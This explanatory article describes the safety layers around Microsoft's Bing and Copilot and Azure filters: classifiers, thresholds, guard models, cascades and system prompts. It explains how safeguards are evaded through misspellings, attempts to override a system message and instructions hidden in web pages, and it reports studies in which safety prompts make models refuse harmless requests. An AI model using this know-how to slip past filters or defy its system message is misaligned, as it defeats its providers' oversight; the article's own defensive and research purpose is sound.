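# Classifiers, content filters and metaprompts in AI search and image generation

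## What are prompt classifiers, content filters and metaprompts, and how do they fit together?

Prompt classifiers, content filters and metaprompts are safeguards that companies build around the generative AI models in search engines, chat assistants and image generators. The model is usually a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict the words in a sequence, or an image model, which turns a description into a picture. Either can produce material that the provider does not want to show anyone, such as encouragement to self-harm or hateful text. Classifiers and filters check what the user sends and what the model produces. The metaprompt is a standing set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's request. Together, a product's safeguards make up its safety stack.

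A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts content into labelled classes. Here the classes are kinds of harmful content, and the classifier usually gives a score for each. A prompt classifier, or input classifier, checks the user's input before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the generated text or image before the user sees it, or as it appears on the screen. A prompt is anything a user sends to a generative system, whether typed, spoken or uploaded as a picture, while the words typed into an ordinary web search are called a query.

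A classifier only produces a score. A content filter combines a detector, such as a classifier, with a rule that acts on the result, for example by withholding the answer if the score for violence passes a threshold. The detector can also be a blocklist, a fixed list of words, names or phrases. In a transparency note on its consumer assistant Copilot, Microsoft (2026) warns that Copilot may not produce creative content when a prompt contains "certain terms". That sounds like a blocklist, although Microsoft does not describe the mechanism. Blocklists are predictable and need little computation, but they ignore context, so a list containing "shoot" would flag a wedding photographer's prompt as well as a gunman's.

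The metaprompt, which many companies call the system message or system prompt, is text written by the provider. Microsoft defines it as "a program that serves to guide the system's behavior", though its sample line is an ordinary English instruction not to provide anything that "could cause physical, emotional, or financial harm". The metaprompt changes what the model is likely to write, but does not check or block anything.

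Developers can also build a safeguard into the model itself by training it further, after its main training, on examples of requests it should decline. This fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so every copy of the fine-tuned model has the same tendency to refuse. The model generates this kind of refusal as its answer, whereas a request stopped by a prompt classifier may never reach the main model. A metaprompt doesn't change the weights, but it works only as far as the model has been trained to follow written instructions. Microsoft lists these safeguards separately, as "input and output classifiers, fine-tuned models, and system messages". Users often cannot tell which of them produced a polite refusal.

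### Measuring a classifier

Recall and false positive rate are two standard measures of how well a classifier works. Suppose that 10,000 prompts arrive and 100 of them are harmful under the provider's policy. If the classifier flags 90 of those 100, its recall, the share of harmful items that it flags, is 90%. If it also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless prompts, its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags, is 2%.

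Only 90 of the classifier's 288 flags are correct, so its precision, the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful, is about 31%. The other 198 flags affect people who did nothing wrong. Precision falls as harmful prompts become rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 prompts are harmful, the same classifier catches 9 and still raises about 200 false alarms, so precision drops to roughly 4% with no change in recall or the false positive rate. A precision figure from a test set full of harmful examples is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic, where most requests are harmless.

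Over-blocking means stopping content that the provider's policy allows, and under-blocking means letting through content that the policy forbids. If the filter in the first example blocks everything that the classifier flags, it over-blocks 198 prompts and under-blocks 10. Because both terms depend on the policy, a filter that stops something most people would find innocent is working correctly if the company forbids it. Lowering the threshold generally reduces under-blocking but increases over-blocking.

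Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers January to June 2026, lists precision, recall, error rate, under-blocking and over-blocking as metrics for the classifiers and filters on queries and prompts, which human reviewers oversee. It gives no values for these metrics. The missing values matter because Bing had about 172 million average monthly users in the EU, so even one wrongly flagged request per thousand users each month would mean about 172,000 wrongly flagged requests a month.

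Error rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong, can be misleading. In the first example, the classifier makes 208 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, or about 2.1%. A classifier that never flagged anything would stop nothing, yet it would make only 100 mistakes and so have a lower error rate.

### From the new Bing to Copilot Search

Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, combining web search with a chat system that ran on OpenAI's large language model GPT-4. Microsoft's document *The new Bing* (2023), last updated that April, names classifiers and metaprompting as two examples of "mitigations", Microsoft's word for methods of reducing potential harm. Others were a waiting list, a compulsory sign-in and a limit on turns per chat.

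Bing already had classifiers and content filters for all search results before it added the chatbot, and Microsoft designed additional prompt classifiers and filters for harms that the new features might cause. The classifiers could flag search queries, chat prompts or generated responses. The system might then withhold the generated content, divert the user to a different topic or send the user back to traditional search. A plain chatbot lacks that last option because it has no page of links to fall back on.

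Metaprompting covered more than safety. The sample line Microsoft published in 2023, "communicate in the user's language of choice", concerns ordinary service. The metaprompt also included an instruction for the model to ground its answers, meaning to base them on the text of retrieved web pages.

Microsoft also tested the model separately from the product built around it. Starting in late summer 2022, it worked with OpenAI to try to get GPT-4, without any additional safeguards, to produce harmful responses. A separate team then attacked the complete Bing application. A bare model and a finished product can behave quite differently, so results from testing one may not apply to the other.

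Bing Image Creator had been running since March 2023, according to Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator adds GPT-4o alongside DALL-E3*, but the April document describes generating poems, jokes, stories and letters, not images. The February 2024 version adds OpenAI's image model DALL-E and widens the definition of a prompt from text to include voice and images (Microsoft, 2024). Its paragraph on classifiers hardly changed and still describes them as classifying text, so it is unclear how, or whether, the system checked finished pictures.

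The product names changed more than the safeguards did. In November 2023 Microsoft renamed the new Bing "Copilot in Bing". On 1 October 2024 it launched a separate consumer service, Microsoft Copilot, while Bing kept its own generative search features, according to Microsoft's (2025) EU report for the second half of 2024. For those Bing features, Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025) repeats the 2023 passage on classifiers and metaprompting almost word for word.

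Three Bing features matter most here:

- Copilot Search, which writes a summarized answer with cited sources and takes follow-up questions. Microsoft introduced it on 4 April 2025, as PPC Land's *Microsoft launches Copilot Search in Bing* (2025) reported. Traditional Bing search can show AI-generated responses as well, according to the comparison in Microsoft's *Copilot Search in Bing*, so a person who types a plain query may still end up reading a model's text.
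- Bing Image Creator, which began with OpenAI's technology and now runs by default on a model of Microsoft's own, MAI Image 2.5, according to Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*.
- Bing Video Creator, which opened on 2 June 2025 and made five-second clips with OpenAI's video model Sora, as PPC Land's *Microsoft launches Bing Video Creator with Sora integration for mobile users* (2025) described. It was still in Microsoft's EU report for the first half of 2026. Its later position is less clear: Bing's video generation relied solely on Sora in March 2026, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI shock as firm shuts down popular Sora AI video generation app* (2026), and TechInformed (2026) gave 24 September as the date on which OpenAI would end outside developers' access to the model.

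### One request through the pipeline

In the sample prompt in the 2023 document, someone planning an anniversary trip in September asks for ideas within a three-hour flight of London Heathrow. The request is harmless, but it still passes through every stage of the process that Microsoft described for Copilot in November 2026.

The system first combines the prompt with the conversation history and the system message, then sends them through several input classifiers. The history is included because a classifier given only the latest message could not distinguish "How much of it would I need?" asked about flour from the same question asked about sleeping pills. The holiday request should not raise any flags, so it moves on to the next step.

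Next, the system determines whether the request needs material from the web and which language model should answer it. Copilot uses models from Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers. Microsoft does not explain how the system makes either choice, but a question about flights and destinations would plausibly need a web search, while a request for an anniversary poem would not.

The selected model then generates a response from the prompt, the recent conversation, the system message and, in this case, the search results. In the 2023 example, the answer suggested Bilbao, Copenhagen, Reykjavik and Stockholm, among other places, with references to the source pages.

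Output classifiers also check what the model has written. Microsoft leaves this step out of its main account of the request's path but mentions it in the note's discussion of Copilot's limitations and risk management. It is clear from this that Copilot has output checks, but not whether they run on the complete answer or on each piece as it appears. If the classifiers find no problem, the traveller gets the list of cities with links underneath.

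Microsoft's shorter description from 2023 said that the prompt, recent conversation history, metaprompt and top search results all went to the language model, which generated the response. There was one model and no stated decision about whether to search, and the classifiers appeared only several pages later, among the mitigations. These included prompt classifiers built for chat, so the description doesn't imply that the early Bing sent prompts to GPT-4 unchecked. The 2026 note adds that the classifiers come before the search decision and the main model, and Microsoft calls them "a crucial first step". The choice among several models is also new. Two models from different developers may have learned to refuse different things, so more depends on the checks outside the model.

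### Why providers use several checks

A prompt classifier checks only the request, so it can't catch a bad answer to an ordinary question, which can occur when the model makes an error or a retrieved web page contains objectionable material. An output classifier can catch that answer, but only after the provider has used compute to generate it, and it may miss a harmful purpose that was plain in the request. The metaprompt can guide the model toward an acceptable answer to a delicate question, while the classifiers can only allow or block.

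Companies can also change these controls faster than the main model. An engineer can add a name to a blocklist, move a threshold or rewrite a line of the metaprompt without touching that model. Retraining it is slow and expensive, and a company that gets its model from another developer may be unable to do it. During the preview of the new Bing, Microsoft reported making changes daily, including improvements to its mitigations, which would hardly have been possible if every correction had meant retraining GPT-4.

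A provider that keeps adding filters, though, may gain less safety than it expects while turning away more of its ordinary users. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. In practice the errors are likely to overlap, because wording obscure enough to get past one classifier has a fair chance of getting past another, so the true figure would be somewhere between 1% and 10%. If each classifier also wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, the two together will block almost 4% if those errors are unrelated.

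## How does a classifier decide that text is harmful?

Most classifiers learn what counts as harmful from examples that people have labelled under a written policy. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service, which other companies can use to check text. Classifiers are still built in much the same way.

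### From a written policy to a score

OpenAI's policy divided unwanted text into five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It split the first three by severity and listed exceptions. Under hate, for example, it treated a call for violence against a group as more severe than a derogatory stereotype, and it permitted neutral mentions of someone's identity and hateful remarks quoted for commentary. These finer divisions reduced disagreement among the annotators who labeled the examples.

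Harmful examples are hard to find. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so an annotator reading at random would go through about 2,500 prompts to find one. OpenAI therefore ran the latest version of the classifier on a large random batch of traffic and gave annotators some texts picked at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen this way received at least one label for unwanted content, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. For the rarest categories, the team also used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write artificial examples.

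Because harmful text is rare, labels are also hard to check: an annotator who marked everything harmless would agree with an auditor on nearly every text. So for each category the auditors reviewed ten texts that annotators had marked as unwanted and ten that the classifier had scored as more likely unwanted than not, which exposed both false alarms and misses.

The classifier began as a small language model. OpenAI replaced its last layer, which would normally predict the next word, with eight small networks that each produce one score. Five scores correspond to the broad categories and three to especially serious subcategories, such as sexual content involving minors. Training adjusts the model's weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

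A classifier of this kind has to infer the rule from what the harmful examples have in common, because it never receives the policy, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. It can infer the wrong rule. Markov and colleagues found that the phrase "all immigrants" could be classified as hate by itself, because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. They countered such errors with matched examples, in which the same insult applied to a group of people in one sentence and to an object, such as a black blanket, in another. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes the same technique, pairing a request for instructions on making a bomb with one on making a cake so that the model does not treat "how to make" as a sign of danger.

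### Severity levels and thresholds in Azure

Microsoft's filters on Azure, the cloud platform where businesses rent AI models, use neural classifiers to grade each text as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In the violence category, "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" is safe. A remark defending the physical punishment of children is low, advice on killing a stranger without getting caught is medium, and a plan to blow up a hospital is high.

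The threshold is the lowest severity level that the filter flags. Microsoft sets it to medium by default in all four categories, for both prompts and generated text, so the filter blocks medium and high content and lets low content through. Customers can choose Low, which flags more, or High, which flags only the most severe content. They need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off.

Microsoft's documentation labels these settings the wrong way round. It calls Low the "least restrictive" and High the "most restrictive", but the description beside each label shows the opposite. Microsoft's *Content Safety Moderation with Windows Copilot Runtime*, which covers a related filter for Windows applications, also shows that lower settings are stricter. On its numeric scale, the medium setting allows levels 0 to 3, while the low setting allows only levels 0 and 1. A customer who relied on the labels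 and chose High for a children's service would get the weakest filter other than no filter at all.

OpenAI's moderation service returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category, expressing the model's confidence that the text breaks the policy. Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* warns that these numbers are not probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such texts are harmful. An Azure severity level grades how bad the text is, which is separate from confidence, since a classifier can be almost certain that a text is only mildly violent.

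In Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI work on the company's foundational technologies, described the Azure service as essential to releasing chat in Bing. Bing's thresholds may still differ from the Azure defaults. To explain why customers adjust thresholds, Bird said that a gaming platform and a classroom need different limits on violent language.

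### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts and 5,000 of them are harmful. Its classifier gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and at a threshold of 0.5 it has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 4,750 harmful prompts and misses 250. It also flags 9,950 of the 995,000 harmless prompts. About 32% of its 14,700 flags are correct.

The other two rows of the table use invented but plausible figures for the same classifier at a higher and a lower threshold.

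| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.1% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 995 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 4,750 | 250 | 9,950 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 5% | 4,950 | 50 | 49,750 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold stops more harmful prompts, but with a growing number of false alarms for each one. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 750 more harmful prompts and adds 8,955 false alarms, or about 12 for each prompt stopped. Lowering it further to 0.2 stops only 200 more and adds 39,800 false alarms, or 199 for each. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. A provider might accept interrupting 199 users to stop one set of instructions for a biological weapon, but probably not to stop one swear word.

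The trade-off between catching harmful prompts and raising false alarms is worse for rare kinds of harm. If self-harm made up 0.04% of a million prompts, the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would catch 380 of the 400 harmful prompts but raise almost 10,000 false alarms, so its precision would be below 4%. This is one reason to set a separate threshold for each category.

Real classifiers can achieve 95% recall at a 1% false positive rate, but the result depends heavily on which harmless texts the tester includes. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested four public classifiers at that false positive rate. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% of the harmful texts in every comparison. Google's ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% when the harmless texts were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they resembled harmful ones, such as a question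 about killing a frozen computer program. Keeping false alarms on such texts down to 1% required a threshold so high that most of the harmful texts passed too. At those lower rates, ShieldGemma would catch between 750 and 1,550 of the 5,000 harmful prompts in the worked example.

### Four ways to build a text classifier

Providers can choose among four main designs, which differ in how long a check takes and in how easily someone can change the policy.

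| Design | How it produces a result | Usual time per check | How to change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Matches words or phrases | Well under a millisecond | Edit the list |
| Small trained classifier | Calculates scores from patterns learned from labelled examples | Tens of milliseconds | Label new examples and retrain |
| Guard language model | Generates a short verdict, often with a category | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Edit the category list, or retrain |
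| Safety reasoning model | Takes in a written policy and generates reasoning before a verdict | Often several seconds | Rewrite the policy |

Azure's default safeguards include **blocklists** as well as classifiers. Blocklists are useful for catching exact words, such as a new slur that has spread quickly. They don't account for context, and they fail when the spelling changes. A list containing "death" would miss "D3ath", which appeared in the training data that Markov and colleagues examined.

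**Small trained classifiers** have become faster since 2022 but work in much the same way. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a small language model converts the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple statistical classifier labels the list. This takes about 38 milliseconds, and the system's recall is above 94.7%. However, the slowest 1% of requests took around 300 milliseconds or more from start to finish, which would be many requests on a service with millions of users. A provider that runs its own main model can instead classify the internal numbers that the model already calculates while processing the prompt. This adds about 4 milliseconds, according to *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*.

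**Guard language models** are language models trained specifically to judge safety. Meta's Llama Guard introduced the design that later guards followed in 2023. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), the guard receives a list of harm categories together with the text and generates "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories the text violates. Because the list is part of the input, a provider can change it without retraining the model. Current guards have 1 to 9 billion parameters, or weights, and need a graphics processor to run at a useful speed, since a check takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

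Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, added a third label, "controversial", for text that one provider might allow and another forbid. To find such text, the Qwen Team trained one strict model and one lenient model by changing the balance of safe and unsafe examples in the training data. When the two models disagreed about a text, the team labelled it controversial. A provider can run the guard in strict mode, where controversial text counts as unsafe, or in loose mode, where it counts as safe.

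On seven English test sets of prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard had an average F1 score of 90.0, compared with 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 75.9 for the newer Llama Guard 4. F1 combines precision and recall into a score out of 100. But the Qwen Team used whichever of the model's two modes scored better on each test set, while a provider has to pick a mode before the prompts arrive. With either mode used throughout, the published scores average about 86, roughly the same as WildGuard's 85.8 and slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0.

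This job may not need billions of parameters. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presented a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters that takes the category names as input, as Llama Guard does, but calculates all its scores in one pass instead of generating words. On short texts it took 26 milliseconds, against 426 for the largest Qwen3Guard, and its average F1 was one point lower on prompts and 1.4 points lower on responses. The researchers work for Fastino Labs, the company that makes GLiGuard. Their classifier did much worse on responses from XSTest, a test set that includes harmless requests resembling harmful ones, where a filter's mistakes are likely to annoy ordinary users. It scored 74.3 there, and Qwen3Guard scored 92.1.

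**Safety reasoning models** take the policy itself as input. With gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, a developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model generates its reasoning and then a verdict. The policy can cover any subject. OpenAI's examples include finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum and fake reviews on a review site. Changing the policy only requires rewriting the document, whereas a trained classifier would need new labelled examples.

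This flexibility does not guarantee accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which models applied several policies to each text and had to get all of them right for the result to count as correct. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, slightly above the general-purpose GPT-5 Thinking at 43.2%, while OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%. OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. The model's written reasoning may also include rules that are not in the policy, so reviewers cannot rely on it to explain why the model flagged something.

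Reasoning takes time because a language model generates text one token, or word fragment, at a time. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), a reasoning guard called GuardReasoner generates more than 280 tokens and takes about four seconds per check, while Llama Guard 3 generates fewer than four tokens and takes about 0.11 seconds. Newer designs do the intermediate steps in the model's internal numbers instead of in words. *RealGuard* (2026), one such design, takes about 57 milliseconds. Times from different tests are not comparable, since Llama Guard 3 took only 29 milliseconds in the *RealGuard* test.

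Reasoning may also not improve the verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares two guards that handle text and images, one that gives a score in a single pass and a somewhat larger one that reasons first. On harmful responses, the single-pass guard was slightly better, with an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6, and about 150 times faster. The reasoning guard did better on prompts, with 78.7 against 75.9, mostly because of images; on text alone the gap was less than a point. When the reasoning guard generated its reasoning afresh, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, which suggests that the written steps had little influence on the result. Both guards had learned a fixed idea of harm from the same training data, so the comparison does not test the main advantage of gpt-oss-safeguard, its ability to apply a policy it was never trained on.

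### Cascades

A provider can use a reasoning model's careful judgement without running it on every prompt by first screening prompts with a classifier that needs less compute. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the classifier checks everything and the reasoning model checks only what the classifier flags. OpenAI does this for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall flag content related to these subjects, and Safety Reasoner then examines that content under a detailed policy.

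If the lightweight classifier's threshold is set at 0.2, it flags 54,700 of the same million prompts, of which 4,950 are harmful. If the reasoning model then recognizes 96% of those harmful prompts and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones that were flagged, the cascade catches 4,752 harmful prompts. That is almost exactly as many as the lightweight classifier alone caught at 0.5, but false alarms fall from 9,950 to 995.

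The cascade also saves computation. Running the reasoning model on all million prompts, at four seconds each, would take about 46 days of processing time. With a first check of 30 milliseconds per prompt, the cascade would take about three days. Even so, OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that safety reasoning had accounted for as much as 16% of total computation in some recent launches.

The 2% in this example may be optimistic, because the harmless prompts that reach the reasoning model are the ones a classifier already wrongly flagged. A cascade also can't catch harmful prompts that the first check misses. In this example, 50 of them never reach the reasoning model, which is why the first threshold has to be low.

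A provider can combine several checks and treat text as harmful if any one of them flags it. This can catch more harmful text, but it can also flag more harmless text. Zaratiana and colleagues combined three of GLiGuard's results this way: its general safety verdict, its harm categories and its detection of known tricks for getting around safeguards. Compared with using the safety verdict alone, this raised F1 from 95.8 to 99.3 on HarmBench, a test set of attacks, but lowered it from 73.0 to 66.9 on OpenAI's 2022 test set, where the extra checks flagged too many borderline prompts.

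### Checking text while the model is still writing

Chat assistants usually display an answer as the model generates it. If the output classifier checks only the complete answer, either the user has to wait for the check or any harmful part is already on the screen. The provider can hold back each portion until the classifier has passed it, or show it immediately and withdraw it if the classifier later flags it. OpenAI sometimes takes the second approach with Safety Reasoner, running it in the background so that OpenAI can still intervene without delaying the answer.

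Checking an answer repeatedly as it grows is wasteful with an ordinary guard, which must reprocess the earlier text each time. Checking a 320-token answer every 32 tokens, for example, means processing 1,760 tokens over ten checks. Na's guard is fast enough to rerun after every sentence anyway. The Qwen Team built a separate version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, that scores each new token as it arrives without reprocessing the earlier ones. It flags an answer only when two tokens in a row are scored unsafe or controversial, so one odd score does not interrupt a harmless reply.

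To train this version, the team needed to know where in each harmful answer the harm began. They cut the answer off after each token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and another model judged the text up to that point unsafe in itself, they treated that point as the start of the harm. The second condition was necessary because language models can turn an innocent opening into something harmful.

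Qwen3Guard-Stream scored about two points lower on average than the version that works on complete text. In 86% of the harmful answers in one test, its first flag came in the sentence where human annotators marked the start of the harm. Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid when a classifier judges an unfinished answer. For example, a paragraph might open with a hateful slogan and then explain why a court banned it, but the classifier has to judge the opening before the explanation is written.

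### Why the same words can deserve different labels

A nurse whose patient has taken too many tablets might ask a chatbot for the largest dose of a particular sedative that an adult can survive. A person considering suicide might ask the same question. In Microsoft's scheme, mentions of self-harm in a medical context are safe, while looking for methods of suicide is high severity, so the question could belong at either end of the scale. A classifier that receives only the question has to give both people the same result.

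Copilot's input classifiers receive the conversation history, which can help them decide whether text is harmful. The history can also mislead them, because anyone can type "I'm a nurse" and the classifiers cannot check whether it is true.

A stricter setting can block messages from people who need help. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who has lost a friend to suicide, is having thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. The default threshold lets this message reach the main model, which can respond with support, but the stricter Low setting blocks it, so the person gets no reply from the model.

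Even with the full context, people disagree about labels. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 hate speech study by Waseem in which the authors, amateur annotators and expert annotators agreed only 14% of the time, mostly because the authors considered text hateful that the annotators did not. The usual remedy is a majority vote, but if most annotators do not belong to the group that a remark insults, the vote can discard the judgement of those who do. The classifier then learns the majority's view as fact. Markov and colleagues also note that much of OpenAI's data came from an American context, which its categories reflect.

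The same disagreement affects the test sets that researchers use to compare classifiers. On Aegis, which has a strict policy, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive test set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Both modes use the same model and differ only in how they treat controversial text. A low score may therefore mean that a classifier makes many mistakes, or that its developers and the makers of the test defined harmful text differently.

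The Qwen Team found that test sets differ more in how they label prompts than in how they label responses. The team suggests that some policy writers let a borderline question through and expect the main model to answer it safely, while others prefer to block it at the start. A company with a dependable output classifier has less reason to block the nurse's question, because it can still check the answer.

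## How does a metaprompt steer the model, and how reliably?

A provider that lets the nurse's question about sedatives through can still use the metaprompt to influence the answer, although the model may not follow it. The provider might instruct the model to explain the signs of an overdose and urge the user to call emergency services, but not to state a lethal dose.

### Instructions in the same stream of text

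A chat model receives one long sequence of tokens and generates its answer as a continuation of it. The provider's software puts the metaprompt first, then the conversation so far and the latest prompt. Special markers show where each message starts and whether it came from the provider, the user or the model. A model trained only to predict text would treat the metaprompt as the opening of a document to continue. Developers give the metaprompt priority by training the model further on conversations in which the good answers follow the metaprompt's instructions.

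With a metaprompt, the model that writes the answer also has to interpret the rule and decide whether the request falls under it. A filter applies its rule outside the model, so the prompt can't change the rule, although the classifier can still misclassify the text.

### What the instructions contain

Microsoft's *Safety system messages*, a guide for businesses that build on Azure, includes a complete example for the customer service assistant of a fictional company, Contoso Electronics. Its companion page, *Safety system message templates*, provides ready-made lines, including the grounding rule in this table.

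| Part of the message | Microsoft's example, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Role | Answer customers' questions about warranties, returns and orders |
| Limits on topics | Give no legal, medical or financial advice, and do not discuss competitors |
| Safety rules | Never produce hateful, violent or sexually explicit content |
| Grounding | Take facts only from the supplied documents |
| How to decline | If the information is missing, say so and give the support address |
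| Format and tone | Be brief and friendly, and use bullet points for lists |

In an image product, the instructions may also tell a language model to rewrite the user's request.

Microsoft's 2023 sample line for Bing, about using the user's language, is easy to follow, and software can check whether the model did. Its 2026 sample line for Copilot, about avoiding harm, requires the model to predict how an answer will affect the reader. An accurate list of a medicine's side effects could protect one patient and frighten another into stopping treatment. Both lines are only illustrations, so they don't show that Bing lacked safety instructions in 2023. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) mentioned that a safety system message guided Copilot in Bing to use a helpful tone and cite its sources.

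Microsoft advises businesses to keep the metaprompt short and to tell the model what to do when it can't comply. It also suggests conditional rules, such as having the model reply with a fixed sentence if a user asks it to infer someone's religion or mental health. Such a rule leaves less to the model's judgement than a general ban on harm.

### Why a safety instruction also blocks harmless requests

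A safety instruction could help the model recognize harmful requests, or it could simply make the model more likely to refuse. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations on eight open models, each with about 7 billion parameters. They wrote 100 pairs of questions, one harmful and one harmless, that shared a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They then examined the internal numbers each model had calculated just before it began its answer.

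Without a safety instruction, the harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups. Adding one shifted both groups in similar directions, towards the region where the model tends to refuse, but did not noticeably separate them further. A safety instruction therefore acts rather like a lower threshold on a classifier.

The answers fit this explanation. Across all eight models, Meta's safety prompt for Llama 2 reduced average compliance with harmful questions from 37% to about 5%, but raised average refusals of harmless ones from about 1% to 8%. Llama 2 had complied with none of the harmful questions even without the prompt, and adding it raised the model's refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 21%. Wording also mattered. The full prompt reduced one Mistral model's compliance with harmful questions from 65% to 20%, while a shortened version reduced it only to 55%.

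Zheng and colleagues then replaced the words of the safety prompt with numbers trained to make the model more likely to refuse harmful questions and less likely to refuse harmless ones. On a separate set of harmful requests, this lowered average compliance from 10.3% to 1.4%. A company that writes its metaprompt in ordinary sentences can't control its effect as precisely. When a model refuses too often, Microsoft recommends removing restrictions that don't apply and stating explicitly what help is allowed.

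### Training models to rank instructions

A metaprompt is of little use if a user can cancel it by asking for the opposite. According to *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a paper by OpenAI researchers (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), models at the time often gave the provider's instructions no more priority than a stranger's. The paper proposed training models to rank instructions by source, with the system message first, then the user's messages, then text from tools, including web pages that may contain hidden instructions.

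The team wanted the model to ignore a lower-ranked instruction only when it conflicted with a higher-ranked one. A car dealer's chatbot, for example, should agree to speak Spanish but not to become a gardening adviser. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed the pieces at different ranks. They then trained the model to give the same answer as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if that was impossible.

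They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained without them. Resistance to attempts to override the system message improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. General ability stayed about the same, but the model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Writing the ranking into the system message without special training worked far less well, as one would expect if a metaprompt's authority comes from training.

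Such training has since become common, and researchers have tried other methods. One adds a priority signal to the numbers that represent each token, so that the model does not have to infer the rank from the markers alone. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes this method but also cites evidence that models trained to separate roles often learn superficial shortcuts instead. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that current methods assign one rank to each kind of message. They therefore cannot settle a conflict between two lines of the same metaprompt, such as "be comprehensive" and "be brief", which Microsoft warns against combining.

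### How often models keep to the system message

Current models usually follow the system message when a user asks for something it forbids, such as saying a banned word, but some do so much more reliably than others. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the AI security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 499 such conflicts, running each five times. On average, the models followed the system message 84.6% of the time, compared with a 96.6% success rate in control cases without a conflict. GPT-5.4 followed it 98.3% of the time, and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%.

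Compliance depended heavily on the kind of rule. Limits on topics and opinions, which matter most to a shop or a search assistant, were followed 93.8% of the time. Rules about which software tools the model could use were followed 71.0% of the time, and a ban on using any tools only 53.2%.

On 99 of the conflicts, models followed a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time. This rose to 93.2% when firmer wording was added, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. A third version also specified how the model should refuse, and the score fell to 85.0%. Because a model could now fail by refusing in the wrong words, the lower score does not necessarily mean that more answers broke the original rule.

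Those scores cannot show how much a model follows a rule because it is in the system message and how much because of the rule itself. A model might choose plain prose over computer code because it usually writes prose. Balp-Straffon and colleagues separated the two effects with 41 pairs of incompatible rules about format and style, such as writing in the past or present tense. They put one rule in the system message and the other in the user's message, swapped them, and compared the results with a control that had both rules in the user's message.

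All eight models followed either rule at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When there was a conflict, they followed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time. Compared with the control, placing a rule in the system message raised compliance by 45 percentage points for Google's Gemma 4 31B but lowered it by 29 points for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It made almost no difference for the older Gemma 3 27B, probably because that model's input format has no separate place for a system message and adds the text to the user's turn.

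Llama failed even though it had an internal signal of which side it would follow. A simple classifier predicted that side with 97% accuracy from the model's internal numbers just before it answered, compared with 80% from the type of rule and the wording alone. The researchers raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% on four of the pairs by altering those numbers. They chose rules that software could check, so whether the same holds for safety rules is unknown.

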